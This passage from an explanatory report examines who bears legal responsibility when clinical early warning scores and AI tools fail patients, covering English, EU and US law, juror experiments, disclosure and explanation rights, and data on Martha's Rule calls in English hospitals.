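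The claim against the vendor is probably the hardest. A low score in a patient who died does not prove a defect, since a score can miss most deteriorations even when it works as expected, as the Epic index does at Stanford. The family would need to find something more specific, such as a mishandled blood result or a known weakness that the vendor kept from its customers. A comparison like the one at Yale could help show that a better design was available. But the vendor could reply that the hospital set the cut-off and the nurse decided not to look.

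*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a general explanation for why responsibility tends to stay with the buyer. It argues that a company can easily hand a task to someone else's software but often can't hand over the duty to defend the result. The technology and the evidence needed to justify its output may then belong to different organisations. In this case, the vendor holds the formula, while the hospital holds the patient's notes and has to face his family. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

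### Why causation is hard to prove

Because nobody checked the man at 2 am, there is also less evidence of what happened to him. Readings from that time might have shown that he was already very ill but still treatable. Without them, medical experts have to estimate when his condition changed and whether treatment would have worked.

In England, a family suing over a death must show that better care would more likely than not have saved the patient. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused compensation to a man whose doctor's delay had cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. He would probably not have survived long term even without the delay, so the court did not treat it as the cause. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

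This rule creates a particular difficulty with faulty software. Suppose an update makes a score too low for one group of patients, and deaths in that group rise from 20 to 30 a year. The update has killed ten people, but the records may not show which ten. For any one family, the chance that it made the difference is 10 in 30, or one in three. In general, if a fault multiplies the risk of death by R and saves nobody, that chance is

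(R − 1)/R

This is more than one half only if R is greater than 2. A fault that increases deaths by 50% could therefore leave all 30 families without a successful claim, unless a patient's own record connects the death to the fault. A regulator with all 30 records could still detect the problem, which is a good reason to have safety duties that do not depend on lawsuits.

Better records would help with part of the proof. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that diagnoses emergency patients and logs the probability of every option at each step. A reviewer can remove a test result, run the case again and see whether the decision changes. In the four cases where the system was confident but wrong, the researchers traced each decision to one imaging report.

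That procedure resembles a court's test of what would have happened without a particular mistake, but it covers only the software. It can't show whether the nurse would have acted on a higher score, or whether treatment would have worked. Bao and colleagues tested their system on past records from 546 admissions, not on a ward. To use the procedure on an early warning score, a hospital would need the vendor to keep the exact version that was running on the night.

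### A wrong alert followed and a right alert rejected

Now suppose a false sepsis alert leads a doctor to give a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure, and the fluid fills her lungs. Causation is easier to prove here because the treatment is recorded in the notes and the harm follows soon after. The family would claim that a competent doctor would have noticed the heart failure. The doctor could say the alert was a reason to act, but this is a weak defence if most such alerts are false, as they were in the Michigan test of Epic's early model. The hospital would be more likely to be held liable if it had made the fluids automatic or disciplined staff for refusing to give them. The vendor could again say that it had never promised a perfect alert.

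In the opposite case, a doctor dismisses a correct alert and the patient dies of sepsis. The vendor faces little legal risk because its product worked. A record, timed to the minute, shows that the doctor rejected the warning. The high rate of false alarms helps him here, since dismissing an alert after examining the patient can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. His defence depends heavily on whether he examined the patient and wrote down his reasons. The family must still prove that earlier treatment would probably have worked.

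### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with software is legally risky for doctors. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who harmed a patient after an AI system gave advice on a drug dose. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

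Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality on a scan. In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, and 73% did when AI had found the bleed but the radiologist had disagreed. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

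If real jurors think the same way, a score does little to protect clinicians when it wrongly reassures them but adds to the blame when they reject a correct warning. A cautious doctor would then follow most alerts, including many false ones. Bernstein and colleagues also found that participants tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the software was wrong. Hospitals could therefore help their staff in court, as well as on the ward, by measuring false alarms.

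These experiments are limited because participants read short descriptions and decided alone. Real jurors hear from experts on both sides and discuss the case, and many claims settle without a trial. English judges normally decide negligence cases without a jury. The experiments are better evidence of what American doctors have reason to fear than of how a particular case would end.

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, cite research showing that doctors change how they practise because of legal risks they do not accurately understand. Doctors who expect blame for rejecting software may follow it against their own judgement. Those who expect blame whatever they do may ignore it completely, so their patients lose any benefit from it.

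### Does the blame fall on the nearest person?

Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

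One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made mistakes. Official accounts put much of the blame on them, although other people had designed the light that misled them.

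The nurse on the surgical ward is in a similar position. She did not choose the score, the eight-hour interval or the number of patients assigned to her that night, but her name is the last one in the notes. If the inquiry ends with her, the hospital may retrain or dismiss her and leave the policy unchanged, and the next nurse will face the same risk.

Elish's argument is based on case histories, so it does not show how often blame falls unfairly on staff. An English court would usually make the trust pay any compensation, so her argument is more persuasive about discipline, professional investigations and the way colleagues and newspapers describe what happened.

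The main reply is that personal responsibility protects patients. The ten American physicians whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed saw their own clinical judgement as the best protection for patients and themselves. A nurse who must answer for her decision has a reason to go and look at the man in pain. She was the only person at the bedside, and she would have less reason to question the score if she could always blame it.

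But responsibility can only have this effect when the person has some control. The physicians also worried that they or their colleagues would default to the software's answer in a busy hospital. Holding the nurse responsible may make her ask about the pain, but it will not give her time to check 20 patients every hour or let her correct a hidden formula. It is fairer, and probably safer, to judge her on what she saw and could do, and the hospital and vendor on the conditions they set.

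### How clinicians divide the responsibility

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about responsibility for harmful prescriptions when AI can prescribe drugs by itself. In each of four invented cases, a patient had a serious reaction to a drug. The respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the developer, the regulator that cleared the software, the health system that used it, the patient's clinician, and the patient, who had consented to its use.

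In two cases, the software prescribed the drug without reporting its confidence level to the clinician. In the other two, it referred the decision to the clinician, who agreed and recorded why. In all four, the average rating was significantly higher for the three organisations than for the two individuals. The gap was least certain when the software had reported low confidence and the clinician had gone ahead anyway.

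This result is weaker evidence about clinicians than it first appears, because the patient always received the lowest rating, which pulled down the average for individuals. A clinician could therefore have been rated as highly as a health system without changing the overall result. When the researchers describe their chart, they make an exception for cases that the software had referred, which suggests that clinicians accepted considerable responsibility in those cases.

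The software's confidence made only a small difference. When a clinician had approved the prescription, respondents rated the clinician 0.16 points lower if the software had been highly confident. When the software had acted alone, they rated the organisations behind it 0.29 points higher if it had been highly confident. Clinicians seem to think that software deserves more of the blame for its mistakes when it is confident, which is a reason to display the uncertainty in early warning scores.

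About 60% of respondents said a regulator, a clinical board or another collective body should set the confidence level below which the software must ask a clinician. Only 5.3% chose AI companies. The greatest worry in the written comments was that blame would fall on the clinician by default. One respondent would never want to use AI if clinicians were held responsible at all.

Most respondents came from a single university hospital system and were judging members of their own profession. Jurors or patients might divide the responsibility differently. The survey was also about software that prescribes drugs, whose decisions the clinician may never see. A nurse who receives an early warning score still decides what to do, so respondents might have held her more responsible.

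### The European Union: duties postponed and a new liability law

The EU's AI Act classes several care uses of AI as high-risk, including triaging emergency patients and deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if device law requires an outside body to check it. The Act does not list early warning scores for ward patients, so whether they are high-risk depends on device law.

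The vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The care organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. These duties address part of Elish's concern, because a hospital that names an overseer without giving that person time or authority would itself be in breach.

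The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and access to public services, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, a family in the EU has to rely on national negligence law, existing device rules and the law on defective products.

Even once the AI Act applies, it will leave gaps. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it excludes NEWS2, even in an emergency department. A hospital that builds a score for its own patients may avoid the outside check that device law requires of vendors, and so also avoid the high-risk category. Care organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a family may take years to bring a claim. Unless another law requires longer storage, the best evidence of what the score showed could be gone by then.

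The revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to the man's family. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the death, but not that the vendor was careless. A court could order the vendor to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the vendor refused. The court could also presume a defect or causal link that the family had shown to be likely, if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult.

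The directive also weakens the vendor's argument about the nurse. If a defect and another person's mistake both contributed to the death, the vendor remains liable to the family for the full damage. But the directive does not cover a hospital's choice of staffing or checking intervals. It excludes information as such, so a paper NEWS2 chart probably does not count as a product. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI.

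### The United States: when a score counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but not how doctors practise. Since 2016, federal law has exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying mainly on the software.

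In guidance from January 2026, the FDA interprets these conditions less strictly than in the previous version. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. LaRocco and colleagues report that software acting autonomously still falls under FDA regulation. The agency also generally still treats alerts for emergencies such as sepsis as devices, because staff have little time to review the reasons behind them. The guidance is current but not legally binding.

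By this test, a program that shows how each measurement contributed to a NEWS2 of 7 has a better claim to exemption than a score with a secret formula. But the vendor first decides whether its product is exempt, so a hospital can't assume the FDA has reviewed a score it buys. Software that sets hours of home care, or predicts how long someone will need a nursing facility, as nH Predict did, may count as administrative and avoid device review.

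FDA review does not settle who pays for harm either. Mansi and Riedl note that FDA approval of a product in the highest-risk class could shield the company from some liability claims. Products that go through a lighter review generally lack this protection.

### The United States: disclosure rules about to end

Another set of federal rules, which took full effect in 2025, requires developers of government-certified record systems to give hospitals information about the predictive tools supplied with those systems. This information includes each tool's intended use, its known risks, the data behind it and any external testing. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) compares these disclosures to "model cards".

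These duties are still in force in early December 2026, but on 28 October the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a final rule that removes them. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule also ends developers' duty under the programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

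National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* attributes ONC's decision to developers' reports that clinicians made little use of the information. This is plausible, since a nurse with an urgent alert is unlikely to open a page about training data. But the committee that buys the score, or an expert witness in a later lawsuit, may badly need that page. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement.

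The old rules had weaknesses too. ONC's *Decision support interventions* leaves developers to decide whether their own tools meet the definition of a predictive tool, and ONC does not check individual algorithms against it. After 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to negotiate for it. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Legal 500 advises care providers to review their contracts.

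### The United States: discrimination through a score

Hospitals have a separate duty not to discriminate through the scores they use. It comes from a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Under the rule, as Kulik and Eckerle (2024) describe it, a care organisation must not use decision tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one it finds.

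The Section 1557 rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to DLA Piper (2024), and it applies to simple scores as well as AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* gives triage flowcharts as an example of a tool without software. The rule does not cover scheduling, staffing or medical coding tools, as McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains, although staffing software can affect who gets checked at night.

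Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, and the rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the regulation stands.

How strictly the government will enforce Section 1557 is less certain. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services ended liability for unintentional discrimination under a related civil rights law, Title VI. It will now treat statistical gaps between groups only as possible evidence of intent. The department's announcement does not mention decision tools, and the two laws have separate regulations. But Section 1557 borrows from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that its ban on racial discrimination also covers only intentional acts.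 That reading would exclude unintended bias, such as the bias in the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

The duty to identify tools has another gap, because it depends on a score's inputs, not its results. The cost-based score left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it today. A similar score without those inputs could fall outside the duty. NEWS2 uses none of the six characteristics. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such scores, but the hospital has no specific duty to check them for it.

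The two sets of federal rules are also poorly matched. According to National Law Review, one sign of reasonable effort is a process for evaluating tools, which may include asking the developer for information. From 28 December, the certification rules will no longer require the developer to have that information, though the hospital will still have a reason to ask for it.

### England: the provider's duty and the professional's

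In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) applies its ordinary rules to care that involves AI. It expects providers to keep equipment safe under the regulation on safe care, and to manage risks and monitor outputs under the regulation on good governance. CQC also wants providers to have clear ways to address harm caused by AI and to investigate when something goes wrong. It can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm.

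For the man on the surgical ward, this approach has an advantage over both device law and the AI Act, because an inspector can ask why the hospital checked him only every eight hours, whether or not the score counts as a device or as AI. But the expectations are general and do not specify how a hospital should test a score or how many missed patients are too many. The commission published new draft assessment frameworks in March 2026 and may add guidance on AI, but for now neither using AI nor going without it leads to any particular rating.

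Product liability in England still falls under a 1987 Act that does not clearly cover software. A family that blames the vendor may therefore have to prove negligence, without the presumptions that help claimants under the EU's new liability law, which does not apply in England.

Social care has even less guidance. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a set of procedures for the London council's staff, acknowledges that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care. It refers social workers to their professional standards, which make them accountable for their practice and require them to record how they reached decisions. A social worker who relies on a faulty risk score is therefore personally accountable for the decision under written standards, but the council has no statutory guidance on how to choose or test the score.

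## What can patients and families learn, contest and set in motion?

A negligence claim may bring a family answers and compensation, but usually long after the harm. Patients and relatives can act sooner by asking whether a score played a part, challenging the result, or calling for someone to come and look at the patient.

### Are patients told about scores?

Hospitals have often scored patients without telling them. In 2020, the health news site STAT reported that a growing number of American hospitals used software to predict which inpatients would get worse or to help plan their discharge, and that most did not tell the patients. The usual defence is that a score is one of many things a clinician considers, and that clinicians don't explain all of them to patients.

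Surveys suggest that most people want to be told when AI is used in their care. Khullar and colleagues (2022) surveyed 926 American adults, and about two-thirds thought it very important to be told if AI had played a big part in their diagnosis or treatment. About 72% would be uncomfortable with a diagnosis from software that was right 90% of the time but could not explain its reasons. In a survey of about 2,000 Americans by Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), about 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care, and about 5% said it was not true at all.

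People asked about "AI" may picture a computer making the diagnosis, so these surveys don't show how many would want to hear about every early warning score. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) propose that hospitals decide whether to notify patients based on how much physical harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information. By that test, a patient has little use for a notice about billing software, but a family told "her score is low" has good reason to ask how staff got the score.

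Since January 2026, Texas law has required care providers to disclose AI used in a patient's treatment, normally by the day treatment starts. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027.

### What a useful explanation contains

A general statement that "we use AI to support your care" gives a patient nothing to check. To question a result, a person needs to know what information went in, where the cut-off was, what staff did because of the score, and what would have changed it.

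The invented patient in the first section had a NEWS2 of 4 at 2 pm. A nurse could tell her daughter that the points came mainly from her mother's breathing, and that 25 breaths a minute instead of 22 would have raised the total to 5, which would have required an urgent assessment. If the daughter thinks her mother is now breathing faster, she knows to ask the nurse to count her mother's breaths again.

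This is harder with a machine-learning score. The smallest change that would alter the result may involve a blood test that the family cannot check. Changing only one input may also produce a combination of values that no patient could have, because many body measurements rise and fall together.

Families who know how to argue may already work out which answers bring more home care funding. So if the agency that sets the funding withholds such explanations for fear of teaching people this, it mainly disadvantages the other families.

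The patient may also need to know how often the score is wrong. A veteran told only that software ranks him in the top 0.1% for suicide risk could take this to mean that he is likely to die by suicide soon, although very few flagged veterans do in any one month.

### When is a score an automated decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if a law authorises it with suitable protection for the person. In the first two cases, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation can use health data for such decisions only with explicit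 consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that only supplies scores can still be making decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

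The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the person's legal protection, because the credit agency would deny having made a decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. Similarly, in care, the organisation often makes the decision while the vendor holds the formula.

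A typical ward alert would probably not meet this test, because a nurse or doctor examines the patient before treatment changes and can see things the score leaves out. A NEWS2 score that a nurse adds up on paper involves no automated processing.

A low score could be different. If a hospital's software assigns patients with low scores to checks every eight hours and nobody considers them individually, the hospital is relying heavily on the score, and a missed check can be fatal. The hospital could reply that nurses are free to check sooner and that the interval makes no difference to most patients. How a court would decide is uncertain, because the SCHUFA case concerned credit and the judgment refers to contracts.

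A binding funding level fits the test much better. Article 22 does not apply to Australia's home care system, but a European system built the same way would probably come under it, because staff could not change a result that determines how much help someone gets. A European government could still use such a system if it passed a law authorising its use and protecting people's interests. Article 22 would therefore give an older person some safeguards, but would not necessarily let the assessor choose a different level.

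For scores between these extremes, the best evidence of their influence may be how often staff depart from them. In Allegheny County, screeners often declined to investigate "mandatory" cases, which would make it hard to argue that the score decided the matter. If naviHealth did hold its staff closely to the software's predictions, as STAT reported, a European court could well have found that staff drew strongly on those predictions, whatever the written policy said.

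### The right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as too great a risk. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, as with the breathing rate in the NEWS2 example. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot simply refuse to give one. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

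This right applies only to automated decisions, so a patient may not have it if a doctor considered the score but made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It lets a person ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or basic rights.

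If a nurse followed a triage tool's advice and sent an emergency patient to the back of the queue, the patient might be able to use Article 86. A patient on a ward could not use it to ask about an early warning score, because the right does not cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. The Act's general start date was August 2026, but the right depends on the high-risk rules, which have been postponed, so it probably has little practical effect until they apply.

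In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules, in force since February 2026, that allow significant automated decisions more widely. Organisations must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The stricter conditions still apply to health data, which almost every care score uses, so the change matters less in care than in banking or recruitment.

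Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Approving every result without looking at the case should not count as meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations about what does. British courts may take the two European rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

### When an agency will not check

A right to contest a result achieves little if the agency refuses to consider that the computer may be wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes such a case in Australia. The case concerned a visa rather than care, but the same obstacles could arise in any agency that relies on automated results.

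A man called Mr D in the report successfully challenged the refusal of his protection visa, and a tribunal sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs to reconsider. Another division of the tribunal then said it had no jurisdiction over his application because the first division had already dealt with it. The department's records showed the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. In October 2023, the system therefore treated his appeal as invalid and automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited.

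Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. The department told him to apply again. It rejected his first application because it wrongly believed he had no valid case pending, and his second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, it replied that "once a decision had been made on an application it cannot be reviewed" and told him not to keep complaining about the matter. It granted his third application.

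By then, Mr D's employer had suspended him and his family had gone without income for more than two months. He had a lawyer and the document that proved his case, and the department already held the information it needed to find the mistake. The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and had neither apologised nor told him how to seek compensation. The department accepted all six recommendations, including a review of why the correction took so long.

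Mr D's case alone cannot show how common such refusals are, but it shows why access to a human reviewer may not be enough. Several officials dealt with his applications and complaints, but for two months none checked whether the original cancellation was right. Many challenges end without a decision on the result. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that 317 of the 606 review requests finalised in Australian aged care by early June 2026 had been withdrawn or had no legal standing.

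### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule increasingly gives patients and families in English hospitals a faster way to act, even if they don't know that a score exists. It is named after Martha Mills, who died in 2021 aged 13. She had injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developed sepsis in hospital. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, repeatedly raised concerns. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reports that a coroner concluded she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

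After her parents campaigned for change, NHS England began the programme in 2024 at 143 hospital sites. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) sets out its three parts:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers.
- Any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient if they think the patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.
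- Patients, families and carers can use the same route at any time.

The caller does not need a high score or a diagnosis to use Martha's Rule. But the rule does not give anyone a right to a particular test or treatment, or a general right to a second opinion. The reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician who is independent of the patient's own team, according to *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper.

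The Martha's Rule programme has reached 221 inpatient sites. In June 2026, the government announced it would extend the rule to maternity and newborn care. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) adds that emergency departments, including their waiting rooms, should have it by March 2028. The emergency department pilot was small, with 69 calls across seven trusts.

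### What the call figures show

According to Penningtons Manches Cooper, hospitals recorded 19,177 calls from September 2024 to July 2026. Of the 5,660 calls about acute deterioration, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 led to another change in treatment. Together, these were about 18% of all calls. Many of the remaining calls were about communication, delayed tests or medicines, so they may also have been useful.

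The number of calls is still small. LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England* reports that July 2026 had the highest monthly total so far, with 1,678. That is fewer than two calls a week per site, or about one for every 900 hospital admissions in England. These figures give little support to the fear that worried relatives would overwhelm hospitals, but they could also mean that many people who need the rule don't use it.

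Claims about lives saved need more caution. *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* (Luck, 2026) bases its headline on 534 calls that led to what it calls life-saving interventions. A month later, NHS England published fuller data, by which time the category had grown to 574 calls. Of these, only 200 led to a recorded move to intensive or high-dependency care, 203 led to a referral to a specialist or a move to a specialist ward, and 78 came under "other". Some of these patients may owe their lives to the call, but others would have received the same care a few hours later without coming to harm. There is no comparison group to show how many.

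NHS England publishes the data as management information. Some hospitals do not report every month, and one patient can account for several calls. The National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund a national evaluation that will examine outcomes and staffing.

From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 81% of these cases, the score would not have triggered escalation, yet 69% of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Families and staff were therefore finding patients who needed help but whom the hospital's cut-offs had not flagged.

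People use Martha's Rule when they think nobody is responding, and a high score usually brings a response, so the 81% figure is not the share of deteriorations that the scores miss. Suppose 100 patients are getting worse, the score flags 80 of them, and staff respond promptly to 78 of those. If the families of the other 22 all call, 20 of the 22 calls (91%) will be about patients with low scores, even though the score flagged 80% of the deteriorations.

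In the other 439 calls (19%), the score was already high enough to require escalation, but someone still felt the need to call. Help may have been on its way in some of these cases. In others, the hospital had failed to respond properly even though the score had flagged the patient.

### Who makes the calls

| Caller | Calls to March 2026 | About acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
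| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |

Families made most of the calls, so a patient without visitors has less protection. An early evaluation at three hospitals, described in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), found that patients, families and staff felt Martha's Rule helped them be heard. It also found barriers for groups including isolated people, older people, and people with cognitive impairments or language difficulties. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, only 32% had heard of the rule, and people with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it.

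The daily question could help patients who would never phone a helpline. Staff had asked it in 78% of the deterioration cases recorded from June 2025 to March 2026. It prompted 448 calls, 80% of which led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Asking every patient takes staff time, but it does not depend on the patient having read a poster or brought a confident relative.

### Staff worry as a trigger

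Staff calls were about twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration. This is unsurprising, since staff are trained to recognise it and can raise other problems elsewhere. It is more surprising that staff needed the helpline at all. Martha's parents told Luck that the staff calls were "clear evidence" of hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to challenge. Some staff may have found the helpline quicker, but it is meant for concerns that nobody has answered.

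Many hospitals also let staff call a rapid response team because they are worried, without first showing that the patient's own team failed to act. Some evidence suggests that worry adds information that a score lacks. Douw and colleagues (2016) asked nurses on Dutch surgical wards to record whether they were worried and which of nine signs they had noticed, such as a change in breathing or a patient saying they felt unwell. An early warning score alone predicted unplanned intensive care or unexpected death with an AUROC of about 0.86, and adding the nurses' signs raised this to about 0.91. However, the nurses' worry may have led to some of the intensive care transfers it appeared to predict.

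Better prediction has not clearly led to fewer deaths. The MERIT trial, published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or carry on as before. Staff could call the team if a patient's vital signs were abnormal or if they were seriously worried about the patient. Hospitals with the team made far more emergency calls, but their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was not significantly lower. The trial tested the whole system, so it does not show what effect allowing calls based on worry had.

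A score and a worry trigger fail in different circumstances. A score of 7 requires the same response from a new nurse and an experienced one, and an auditor can check whether they gave it. A worry trigger depends on who is on duty, how well they know the patient and whether they expect criticism for a false alarm. The score can also influence it, since a nurse who has just seen a total of 1 may dismiss her concern and not call. A hospital can reduce that risk by having nurses record their concern before the software displays the total.
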